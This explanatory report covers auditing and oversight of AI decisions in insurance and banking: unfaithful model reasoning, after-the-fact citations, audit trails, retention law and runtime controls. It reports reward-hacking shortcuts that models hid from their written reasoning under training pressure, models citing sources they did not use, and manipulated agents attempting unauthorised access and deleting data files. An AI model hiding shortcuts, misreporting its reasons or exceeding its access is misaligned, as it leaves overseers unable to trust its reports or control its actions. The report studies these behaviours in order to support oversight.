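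Final answers contain less of this information than the written reasoning does. Young searched for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An insurer that stores only the agent's final recommendation may lose a clue that appeared in the reasoning.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used news articles instead of artificial hints, removing one article at a time from the material given to a small forecasting model. In 460 cases, this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of them (23%) the written reasoning did not change. Similarly, removing the manager's note from the complaint file could change the recommendation without changing the stated reasons.

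### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

Developers can make a model's written reasoning look better without improving its behaviour. Google found an example when it analysed a small training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on that reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not otherwise work.

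*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run in which the training process could see the model's reasoning. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The first run was not part of any production model.

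An insurer could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its compliance team sees the words "serial claimant" in the agent's reasoning and asks the supplier to train the model not to write such things. The words may disappear while the note still affects the recommendations. Removing the note from the files the agent reads would be safer.

In future, a model's written reasoning may also show less of its calculation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

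### Filing reasoning text as the explanation

A firm that files an agent's reasoning as its explanation can prove that the system generated that text, but not that the text gives the real reasons for the outcome. The firm could therefore break the law where it must explain how it actually used someone's data, as the Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Some suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out still more.

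The insurer should keep the text anyway, but label it as output from the system. If the reasoning mentions the manager's note, the handler has good grounds to investigate. If it does not, the note may still have influenced the recommendation. Because it can reveal such problems, written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is not fully faithful, as researchers cited by Young argue.

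Keeping the text also creates a risk. If the reasoning refers to the "serial claimant" note but the letter to the customer cites only clause 4.2, the insurer's own records will cast doubt on the letter in any later dispute. Someone at the insurer should compare the reasoning with the letter before it goes out.

### Requiring a passage for every claim

The insurer can require the agent to cite a passage for each factual statement. If the agent states that the theft happened at 10 p.m., for example, it would have to cite a line in the police report. Ordinary software can catch invented quotations by checking that the document exists and contains the quoted words. A person or a second language model can then judge whether the passage supports the statement.

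*Loyal Agents* (2026) contains a strict version of this second check. A language model assesses each stated reason using only the evidence cited for it, and marks whether that evidence fully or partly establishes the reason. In the laptop case, the line in the police report reads "owner discovered theft at 22:00". A careful check would mark the agent's statement as only partly supported, because the line gives only the time of discovery. The insurer would then see the main weakness in its case before the customer had to point it out.

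The check still cannot show why the model made its recommendation. As *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains, it tests whether a source could support a statement, not whether the source caused the model to make it. Many travel policies have similar wording, so a model could have learned "8 a.m. to 8 p.m." in training and cited clause 4.2 afterwards. This would do no harm if the customer's policy had the usual hours, but if the insurer had extended the cover to 11 p.m., relying on the learned hours would lead to a wrongful rejection.

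In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory in this way. They took questions that a model had answered from a set of passages, replaced a fact in the passages with a false one, and asked again. They classified an answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false fact and from memory if it repeated the original. Among the answers they could classify, the share from memory ranged from 1.2% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

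Abbas and colleagues also tried several automated support checks, which did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. They attribute this to a model choosing a source that agrees with its remembered answer. That explanation is good for normal use but does not fit their test, which removed the original fact from every passage. For one model, the cited passage contained the stated fact in none of the 35 answers from memory, but in 96.5% of the cited answers based on the passages. A simple text search would therefore have worked better than the language-based checks. An insurer should use ordinary code to compare dates, times and amounts with the cited passage, whatever other checks it runs.

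A model can also change which source it cites for superficial reasons. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still available. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9–15% of citations moved to the text containing the planted words, compared with 3% on a set based on other web pages. Training models to give correct answers did not help.

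*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) repeats a much higher figure from an earlier study, which found that models attach up to 57% of citations after the fact. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the earlier study had no control run without planted words, and they show that its method can produce a very high rate even when the planted words have no such effect. The newer figures are more reliable, but they come from models with at most 15 billion parameters. Abbas and colleagues found that, within one family of models, larger models generally answered from memory more often, so the insurer should not assume that a larger model solves the problem.

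### Measurements from inside the model

Tools that read a network's internal activity might show that the model represented the customer as dishonest, but not that this affected the recommendation. Stronger evidence comes from altering a signal inside the network and checking whether the answer changes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* notes that these methods are often expensive, can miss subtle influences and need full access to the model. An insurer that rents its model rarely has that access.

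An easier measurement uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, which some suppliers disclose. The insurer could compare the probability of "8 p.m." with and without the policy in the model's input. If it is already 90% without the policy, the model could have supplied the time from memory. Abbas and colleagues found this to be the best of ten methods for identifying answers that came from memory, with an average AUC of 0.79, but still not accurate enough to act on. A detector of that quality might catch 70% of memory answers and wrongly flag 25% of the others. If 80 out of 1,000 answers came from memory, it would flag 286, including 230 false alarms. Even when the model could have supplied the time from memory, it may have taken it from the policy.

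### Changing one fact in the file

The insurer can get better evidence by changing the file and running the agent again, which requires no access to the model's internals. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of tests for medical AI, also concludes that researchers should test faithfulness by changing the inputs rather than only scoring the output.

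The agent's answers vary from run to run, so one run of each version is not enough. The insurer might run each version 20 times and get results like these, which are invented for illustration.

| Version of the file | Runs that recommend rejection | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 of 20 | The recommendation is fairly stable |
| Theft discovered at 3 p.m., car parked at noon | 2 of 20 | The time matters a great deal |
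| Policy covers theft until 11 p.m. | 12 of 20 | The agent often fails to apply the actual wording |
| Manager's note removed | 11 of 20 | The note affects many of the recommendations |

The agent's stated reason was partly right, since the time of the theft clearly mattered. But the manager's note also mattered, perhaps because the file doesn't show whether the thief broke in before or after 8 p.m. A handler who saw only the stated reason would not have known that the note played a part.

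The changes have to be consistent and believable. Abbas and colleagues first edited only the text of their passages. When they also edited the titles, the measured share of answers from memory roughly halved. The insurer must therefore change the time everywhere it appears, including in the customer's letter and the captions of photographs. Extreme changes can also distort the result, so changing the time of the theft to 3 p.m. is a better test than changing the date to 1850. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2–5 years, one model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by 120–200 years. The largest model in their test often reported the false fact and added that the source seemed wrong.

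As with credit scores, changing one fact at a time can miss a cause, for instance if the customer had also failed to prove that they owned the laptop. The system may also have changed since it first read the file. The insurer should run the test on a copy of the agent that has no access to email or payments. It should reuse the original search results where it can, so that only the chosen fact differs.

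### Leaving the final rule to code

The insurer can avoid part of the problem by giving the language model less to decide. The model reads the file and extracts the facts that clause 4.2 depends on, along with the passage each fact came from. Ordinary code then applies the clause. If the car was locked and the theft happened between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., the code returns "covered". If the theft happened outside those hours, it returns "not covered". If the time is uncertain, it sends the case to a handler.

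This makes the last step as easy to explain as a scorecard. The manager's note cannot affect the rule directly, because the code has no input for it. When the insurer changes the hours in its policy, it can change two numbers and test the new rule on old cases instead of relying on the model to apply the new wording.

The language model can still get the facts wrong. If it enters 10 p.m. as the time of the theft instead of the time of discovery, the code will reject the claim every time. The manager's note could make this mistake more likely by influencing how the model reads an ambiguous report. If a decision depends on four facts and the model extracts each correctly 98% of the time, all four will be right in only about 92% of cases, assuming the errors are independent. But a handler can check four facts against short passages in a few minutes, which is much easier than judging a page of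 fluent reasoning.

### Auditable by Construction

Explicit structure can also control which documents a language model receives. *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) describes a design for answering questions about company finances. It stores the documents in a knowledge graph, a database that records how named things are connected. The graph links a company to its annual report, the report to a page, and the page to a piece of evidence.

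When someone asks for Amazon's net income in 2019, the software looks up "Amazon", "net income" and "2019" in the graph and follows the links from them. It scores each piece of evidence and rejects anything that belongs to another company. It then passes the best items to a language model, which writes the answer with citations. As it works, the software records the links it followed and the reason for each rejection, so a reviewer can see why a piece of evidence reached the model.

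Lunyakin compared this design with ordinary keyword search on 145 questions from FinanceBench, a public test based on company reports. The table shows the main results.

| Measure | Knowledge graph design | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, strict automatic marking | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| Citation score, where 1 is perfect | 0.515 | 0.463 |
| Evidence from the wrong company | 0% | 16.8% |
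| Evidence from the wrong period, where the question named one | 20.5% | 23.0% |

Lunyakin reports that the design did not make the answers more accurate. It improved the citations, but with a score of 0.515, a reviewer would still find about half of them missing or wrong. The clearest gain was in keeping out other companies' documents. For the Amazon question, keyword search ranked a page from Nike's annual report just above the correct page. A keyword search simply filtered by company might have done as well, but Lunyakin did not test one.

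A fifth of the evidence came from the wrong year because the period was only one factor in the scoring, not a fixed limit. An insurer that copied the design should make the policy version a fixed limit, because clause 4.2 may have specified different hours last year.

The test was also easy in some respects, since the system chose from just 189 prepared pieces of evidence. It used one small language model, which may partly explain the low accuracy. Lunyakin did not measure the cost of building the graph or check whether the records help reviewers work faster or catch more mistakes. The records also end when the language model receives the evidence, so they can prove that the model received clause 4.2 but not that it relied on the clause.

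### When explicit rules are worth the cost

The reason to combine language models with explicit rules is that each does work the other does badly. Code cannot easily extract the time of a theft from a rambling letter, and a language model may apply the same clause inconsistently. In a combined system, the insurer can measure the two kinds of error separately by checking the extracted facts against a sample of files and testing the rule on every hour of the day.

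The main drawback is the work of writing and maintaining the rules. An insurer with 40 policies that each contain 60 exclusions would have up to 2,400 rules to write, test and update, although many would be similar. Each rule is also someone's interpretation of a contract, so a lawyer's mistake can affect every customer with that policy until someone notices it.

Some terms cannot become simple rules. Whether a customer took "reasonable care" depends on the circumstances, and code that reduced it to a checklist would treat some customers unfairly. A rule about hours also cannot deal with a complaint that the insurer never drew the customer's attention to clause 4.2. Explicit rules are therefore most useful for common decisions that depend on dates, amounts and limits. For other decisions, the model can gather the relevant passages for a person to decide.

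### What the insurer can truthfully tell the complainant

The insurer cannot truthfully write that the theft happened at 10 p.m., because the file does not establish this. It also should not write that "the AI rejected your complaint because of clause 4.2", because the insurer's own tests suggest that the manager's note also had an effect. It should remove the note from the file and give the complaint to a handler who has not seen the note or the agent's recommendation.

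Suppose this handler obtains footage from the car park that shows the break-in at 9.15 p.m., and rejects the complaint. In its letter, the insurer can say that it used AI to read the file and suggest an outcome, and that a named person reviewed the evidence and decided. It can quote clause 4.2, describe the footage and explain that the clause would have covered the theft if it had happened before 8 p.m. These statements are true whatever happened inside the model. If the handler had merely clicked "approve", the insurer could not truthfully say that a person decided.

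If the customer asks why the AI recommended rejection, the insurer can answer that the system cited clause 4.2, but that nobody can confirm this was its only reason. The insurer can add that, in tests on copies of the file, the time of the theft and a staff member's comment both affected the recommendation. It can also explain that the complaint was therefore decided afresh by a handler who had seen neither the comment nor the recommendation.

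## Building an audit trail from which a decision can be reconstructed

Mills writes that a useful answer "is not enough if the basis for it cannot be reconstructed". To reconstruct a decision is to work out afterwards, from records, how a system or a person reached it. The law firm Freshfields (2026) takes this as a sign of what regulators will expect, but the review does not list the records firms would need.

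*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, proposes testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, the documents the system looked up, the tools it used, its output and anything people did. The review may take place two years later, when the supplier has replaced the model and the employees who ran it have left, so the firm has to decide what to store before it makes the decision.

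### The record of one blocked payment

Suppose a bank's fraud model, a set of boosted trees with 30 inputs, blocks a customer's online payment of €552 to an electronics shop in Portugal. The table shows what the bank might store.

| Item | Entry | What the bank can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | P-0048217 | Which records belong together |
| Request as received | €552, electronics shop, Portugal, online; 14 October, 19:42:07.118 | Whether the bank's software misread the request |
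| Inputs to the model | Amount £480; customer's average purchase £38; phone risk score 82 out of 100; 27 others | What the model used to calculate the score |
| Source and age of each input | Average purchase: bank's database, updated at 02:00. Phone score: supplier's version 5.3, received at 19:42:07.131 | Whether an input was old, or wrong at its source |
| Versions | Fraud model 7.2; rule set 118 | Which model and rules to rerun |
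| Output and limit | 41% risk of fraud; the bank blocks above 30% | Why this score led to a block |
| Action | Bank declined the payment at 19:42:07.176 | Whether the bank followed the output |
| People involved beforehand | None | Whether the decision was fully automated |
| Reasons, added at 19:43:10 | Typical purchase 5%; phone score +17 points; country +9; amount +6; other inputs +4 | The main factors behind the 41% |
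| Later events | At 20:15 the customer confirmed the purchase and employee 3381 lifted the block | How the bank corrected the mistake |

The bank needs to keep both the original request and the model's inputs because software can introduce errors between the two. If the software reads a purchase of ¥9,000, worth about £45, as £9,000, the model will give the payment a high score, which would be correct for the larger amount. If the bank kept only the inputs, its decision to block the payment would look reasonable.

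Missing values need their own entry in the audit trail. If the phone company does not reply in time, the bank's software may substitute an average score of 35. An investigator who finds only "35" will assume that the company checked the phone. Khatchadourian recommends recording missing data differently from a result that was empty.

An input's age is also different from the time the model read it. The average purchase in the table was more than 17 hours old, so the table left out anything the customer bought that day. Ren and colleagues point out that OpenTelemetry, a common standard for software logs, has no field for an input's age in its conventions for AI systems, so a bank that adopts the standard has to add one.

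If an employee takes part in the decision, the bank should record more than the employee's name. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisation chart does not prove human oversight. The evidence consists of the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, the event that triggers a review, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A bank could also store what the reviewer saw, how long they had the case open and whether they changed the result.

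The bank should keep the same record for payments it allows. Some of them will turn out to be fraudulent, and a customer who complains about a block may ask why a similar payment went through the week before.

### Recording what an agent did

An agent makes a series of choices, so its audit trail has to preserve each step. Suppose a bank uses an agent to settle disputed card payments, and a customer disputes a £180 hotel charge.

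| Time | Step | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November, 10:02:11 | The agent starts work | Instructions, version 14; the customer's message; the model's name and the settings the bank actually sent |
| 10:02:15 | It looks up the payment | Request: payment 7731. Result: £180 to a hotel on 29 October |
| 10:02:19 | It searches the refund policy | Section 3 of version 9; two rejected passages and the reasons |
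| 10:02:26 | It asks the hotel for a receipt | The text of the email and the mail system's confirmation |
| 5 November, 10:02:26 | The deadline passes | No reply from the hotel |
| 10:02:31 | It tries to refund £180 | Limit in force: £100 without approval. The payment system refuses |
| 14:31:08 | An employee approves the refund | Employee 2207, authorised up to £500, had the file open for six minutes |
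| 14:31:10 | The agent refunds £180 | The payment system's confirmation number |

The record must include the permission in force at the time of the decision. If the bank raises the limit to £200 in December, an investigator who checks the current setting will wrongly conclude that the refund never needed approval. Mills similarly says that when agents act for consumers over days or weeks, a firm has to show that a still-valid authority covered each action.

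The audit trail should also include failed attempts, because a log of only successful steps would omit the agent's attempt to exceed its limit. Khatchadourian advises keeping each retry separate from the attempt before it, because a later success can otherwise obscure what happened first.

Standard connections between agents and tools may not produce a record from which a decision can be reconstructed. Mills notes that the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, has no strong audit standards or guarantees of identity. The search step can also leave gaps. Lunyakin's knowledge-graph design records why it rejected a passage, but it only counts passages that qualified and were then left out of the final selection. If the decisive clause was in one of those passages, an investigator would not find it in the audit trail.

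Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of information that a reviewer needs, from timestamped inputs to records held by outsiders. None of the studies they reviewed recorded all ten. The studies most often recorded the weakest evidence, the agent's own reasoning and confidence, which Ren and colleagues treat as a claim to test. They least often recorded human intervention, external records and reruns on identical inputs.

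The paper's invented example shows why outside records are valuable. A false headline reports that analysts have upgraded the chipmaker NVIDIA, and a trading agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. The agent's log wrongly shows 3,000 shares, and the error can be detected only because the broker's statement shows 2,800.

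The false belief also affects more than one decision. If every entry in the agent's memory has a number, and the record of each decision lists the entries the agent read, an investigator can search for the headline and find both orders. The agent may have used the belief to write new entries, so the search has to follow those too. Finding every later decision that a corrupted input affected is an open problem, according to Ren and colleagues.

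### How linked records expose later changes

An investigator also has to know whether anyone altered the trail after the complaint arrived. Firms can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data. The software includes each record's fingerprint in the calculation of the next one, which links the records in a chain:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$$

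Here $r_n$ is the new record, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, the two bars mean joining them together, and $H$ is the hash function.

A toy version computes each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by three, adding the new fraud score and keeping the last two digits. With scores of 41, 87 and 22, and a starting value of 0, the fingerprints are 41, 10 and 52. If somebody later changes the 87 to 27, the second fingerprint should be 50 and the third 72, but the log still holds 10 and 52, so a check reveals the change.

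If there were only 100 possible fingerprints, a forger could easily find a different record with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share one.

Someone who controls the entire log can still change a record and recalculate every later fingerprint. The bank can detect this if it sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor, every hour. Each 32-byte fingerprint covers all the records before it, so a forger would have to alter the auditor's copy as well. Records added since the last fingerprint was sent can still be changed without detection.

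A break in a chain of linked fingerprints shows that a log has changed but does not restore the original. In the experiments behind Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents*, the test software rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions had varied and left their lists of tool results empty. Linked fingerprints would have exposed the rewriting, but the results could have been recovered only from a second copy.

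The chain also cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. If the phone company sends the wrong risk score, the bank will preserve the wrong score. Khatchadourian's software logged a temperature setting that it never sent to Claude, and a chain would have preserved that entry too. To catch false entries, the bank has to compare its log with outside records, such as those of the card network or payment system.

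The log also does not show that an entry is missing if the software failed before writing it. The bank can detect such gaps by comparing totals. If the card network sent 2,000,000 requests in a day and the log holds 1,999,950 decisions, 50 are missing.

### Replay and reconstruction

The bank can replay the blocked payment by rerunning fraud model 7.2 on the 30 stored inputs. If it gets 41% again, the stored score is consistent with the stored model. But replay would not show that employee 3381 lifted the block, or that the phone score came from a supplier. The bank learns these facts by reconstructing the decision from good records, which does not require a working model.

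Replaying an agent is harder because its tools may return something new. In a live rerun, the agent calls the tools again. If the hotel has since sent the receipt, the agent may reach a different decision. In a controlled replay, the bank gives the agent the stored results. The agent may then request something it did not request the first time, for which the bank has no stored result. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle such requests. The simplest rule is to stop the replay and record where it diverged from the original run.

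The bank must also decide what counts as the same behaviour, because an agent can reach the same decision through different steps. In one of Khatchadourian's older tests, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of the data problems, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%.

One of the problems was a trade with a negative price. All three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only one logged a call to a tool that would alert a person. If the bank compared only the decisions, it would miss a difference that could determine whether anybody looked at the trade. In a separate test on compliance alerts, GPT-OSS 20B used the same sequence of tools for three alerts in every run but did not always reach the same decision.

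A language model's answers can vary even when nothing has changed, so a replay that gives a different result does not prove that the log is false. Even when the replay gives the same result, the model may have reached it for different reasons.

### When the supplier has changed or withdrawn the model

A firm cannot replay a decision if the supplier changes or withdraws the model and keeps no copy of the old version. The supplier's description of the model is a poor substitute because it can be wrong. Ren and colleagues report a test in which the models' knowledge ended three to six months earlier than their suppliers had stated.

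The bank can reduce the problem by asking for contract terms that provide a fixed model version, notice before any change, and access to the old version for as long as customers are likely to complain. If the supplier refuses that access, the supplier might still agree to keep the old version and rerun cases on request. The bank should also ask for the supplier's identifier for each request, so that the two companies can match their logs.

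Before the old version of the model becomes unavailable, the bank can run it on a few thousand typical cases, several times each, and store the answers. An investigator can later use these answers to see how the old version usually treated cases similar to a particular customer's, though not to replay that customer's case.

The bank can keep its own copy of an open-weight model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. The bank must also keep the software that ran the model, and may still get different answers on new hardware.

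Even without the language model, the bank can replay the rest of the system by rerunning the ordinary code that acted on the model's stored output. For example, if the agent asked to refund £180, the bank can check whether the limits in force at the time should have blocked the request.

*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this approach on 44 records of agents developing trading strategies. It reran the validation and backtesting, but reused the saved proposal from the component that judged the strategies. It also asked a language model to find specific evidence in the records.

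| How the study presented each record | Evidence found | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files sorted by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, unsorted | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The language model had a limited number of lookups, so a patient human investigator might have found more in the unsorted files. But complaint handlers also have limited time. A bank should link every record to its case number and to the step before it, because saving the files is not enough to reconstruct a decision.

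### What a complete log does not explain

A complete log shows what happened, but it doesn't by itself show why. For the blocked payment, it shows that the model produced 41% and that the bank's limit was 30%, but explaining the 41% requires a separate calculation.

No such calculation is reliable for the agent. The log shows that the agent opened section 3 of the refund policy and later asked to refund £180, but not that the policy led to the request.

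The cause of a failure can be hard to find even when the log covers every step. In a test cited by Ren and colleagues on failed runs by groups of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of the runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. A bank that wants to know why an agent acted still has to change the file and rerun the agent, which it can do only if the log has preserved the agent's original input.

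### How much storage the records need

Suppose a bank makes 2 million payment decisions a day and its AI agents handle 50,000 cases. A 5 kB payment record can hold all 30 inputs and their sources. An agent's record might take 2 MB because it contains documents and the results of every tool call.

| | Payment decisions | Agent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Records per day | 2 million | 50,000 |
| Size of each record | 5 kB | 2 MB |
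| Storage per day | 10 GB | 100 GB |
| Storage over five years | About 18 TB | About 183 TB |
| Monthly cost of five years' records at $20 per TB | About $365 | About $3,650 |

At this illustrative price, the bank would pay about $4,000 a month to store one copy of everything, or $8,000 for two. A large bank cannot credibly argue that storage costs prevented it from keeping a record. It will probably spend more on organising the records, protecting them and controlling who can read them than on storing them.

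If every agent case includes the same 500 kB policy manual, the copies take up 25 GB a day, a quarter of the total. To save space, the bank can store one copy of each version and put only its fingerprint in the case record. It must then keep each version for as long as it keeps any case that refers to it.

### How long firms must keep the records

No single rule covers all these records. The table gives the main minimum periods.

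| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers' automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers' automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading (RTS 6) | Every order a high-frequency trader places | Five years |
| EU Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, Article 25 | Investment firms' orders and transactions | Five years |
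| UK FCA Handbook, SYSC 9 | Records of investment business under the UK's version of the EU rules | Five years |
| UK FCA complaints rules | Complaints and how the firm resolved them | Three years, or five for that investment business |
| UK Money Laundering Regulations 2017 | Customer checks and supporting transaction records | Five years after the transaction or relationship ends |
| US Regulation B, § 1002.12 | Credit applications and the information used to assess them | 25 months after notice of the decision, or generally 12 for businesses |
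| US SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers' main ledgers | Six years |
| US SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers' order records and business communications | Three years |

The AI Act's logging duties start in December 2027, along with its other rules for high-risk systems in finance. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a lender must decide which fields it needs.

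Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the firm that uses a system must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the same minimum for the provider. A bank that rents a model may not control the supplier's logs, so it needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep them or hand them over. Financial firms must store their logs with the documentation they already keep under financial services law.

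Trading rules are more specific. RTS 6 also requires firms to record every material change to their trading software, including when it happened, who made it, who approved it and what it changed. A lender could usefully record the same four details for changes to its credit model. FINOS's *Regulatory Compliance and Oversight*, guidance from an open-source organisation for the financial industry, treats AI interactions, recommendations and outputs as records that firms must retain under existing EU and US rules. On that reading, a broker must keep an AI agent's messages to clients even though no employee wrote them.

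Rule 17a-4 also addresses tampering. Broker-dealers can use either storage that nobody can overwrite or a system that keeps a timestamped trail of every change and deletion and can recreate the original record. A hash chain can support the second option, but it cannot recreate the original record.

The minimum retention periods are sometimes shorter than the time a customer has to sue. A US lender may delete a consumer's application after 25 months, but the applicant has five years to bring a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In England, customers usually have six years to sue for breach of contract. A firm that deletes all its records as soon as the law allows may therefore have to defend a decision it can no longer reconstruct.

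### Privacy law and the right to erasure

Keeping everything for ever would breach the GDPR, which requires firms to collect only the personal data they need (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. This right does not apply where a firm needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so a customer generally cannot make a bank delete a record that the law requires it to keep.

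The AI Act does not override these rules. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, and the amending regulation on EUR-Lex states that the Act does not affect the GDPR. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. A firm that keeps logs for longer needs a further reason, such as another record-keeping rule or the period in which customers can sue, and the chance that the logs might be useful one day is not enough.

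The bank can keep each part of the record for a different period. UK customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so the bank might keep all the inputs for that long. It could then delete sensitive details, such as the phone's exact location, and keep the score, the versions, the reasons and the action for six years. Once the inputs are deleted, the bank can no longer replay the decision or calculate new reasons, so it should calculate and store the reasons first.

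Personal data is harder to remove from agent records because they contain free text. A customer who disputes a charge may mention that they were in hospital, and the agent may repeat this in a search, an email and its written reasoning. If the bank stores the customer's message once and links to it from other records, it has fewer copies to find. The bank can also withhold details the agent does not need, which reduces the privacy risk and prevents those details from influencing the decision.

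Erasure also conflicts with the hash chain, since deleting a record makes the chain look tampered with. The bank can avoid this by storing personal data separately and putting only a hash of it in the chain. When the bank deletes the data, the hash stays and the chain still passes the check.

A plain fingerprint is not private enough, however, because someone could guess the data and check whether the fingerprint matches. UK account numbers have eight digits, so there are only 100 million possibilities, and a computer that tests 10 million a second could find the right one within ten seconds. The bank should add a long random value to the data before it calculates the fingerprint, and store that value with the data. Once the bank deletes both, nobody can test guesses against the fingerprint. The chain will still prove that a record existed, but the bank will no longer be able to show what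 was in it.

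## Overseeing decisions while the system runs

A bank can limit the harm from a decision before it can explain the decision, for example by letting customers release blocked payments from their phones.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses the term "compensating controls" for the measures a firm takes when it cannot fully explain a system. The June consultation draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists stricter limits on how firms use the system, comparisons with a second model, more testing and closer human oversight. If these controls cannot reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, the firm should consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if it performs worse.

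### Limits, approvals, alerts, stops and fallbacks

The agent described earlier can refund disputed card payments of up to £100 without approval. On a normal day it might make 2,000 refunds averaging £40, or £80,000 in total. The £100 limit applies only to individual refunds, so a fault that refunded £99 to each of 50,000 customers would cost £4.95 million without breaking the rule. The bank therefore also caps total refunds at £15,000 in any hour, which limits the loss whatever goes wrong inside the model. The cap is about twice what the agent refunds in the busiest hour of a normal day.

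The payment system should enforce these limits in ordinary code, because a language model may not follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. The code would block the 151st £100 refund in an hour whatever the customer wrote. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which testing at a large life insurer showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

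The second control is human approval for costly or irreversible actions. If 3% of refunds exceed £100, staff have 60 to approve each day. At ten minutes each, that is work for two people. The bank should apply the limit to the whole dispute, because otherwise the agent could split a £180 refund into two of £90. Some actions need approval even if little money changes hands. Cancelling a home insurance policy costs the insurer almost nothing, but the customer would be uninsured if the house burned down the next day. A delay can sometimes replace approval. If the bank holds a transfer for an hour, staff or the customer can cancel it in that time.

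Alerts on a model's results show that something has gone wrong even when nobody knows why. Suppose the bank's fraud model checks 2 million payments a day and flags 0.5% of them, which is 10,000 a day or about 70 every ten minutes. If a fault doubles the rate, an alert set at 120 flags in ten minutes will reach staff after the model has wrongly flagged about 70 payments, while a daily report would reach them after 10,000. Payment traffic changes through the day, so the bank should base each alert on past figures for the same hour. The FSB draft says it is generally better for firms to set such thresholds before they see the results. A manager who sees a bad figure first may find a reason to call it acceptable.

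Somebody must also be able to stop the system. The options in the draft range from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people. The bank should stop an agent by withdrawing its access to payments, which works even if the agent ignores instructions. The night-shift supervisor needs the authority to do this without first contacting a director. The supervisor also needs a list of unfinished cases, because the agent may have promised a customer a refund but not yet paid it.

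A bank that stops its fraud model has no check on payments unless it has a fallback. The fallback could be a few fixed rules, such as holding any payment above £1,000 to a new recipient and allowing the rest. These rules would miss more fraud, but the bank may need them for only a few hours. For important systems from outside suppliers, the draft suggests arranging a second supplier or a way to continue the service manually. Staff need to practise the manual process, because people who have not judged a payment without AI for two years will be slow when the AI fails. DIGIT lists the loss of employees' skills among the risks in the FSB's final report.

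### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in conventional software. The program contained no machine learning, and a programmer could read every line of it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. That function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest the function.

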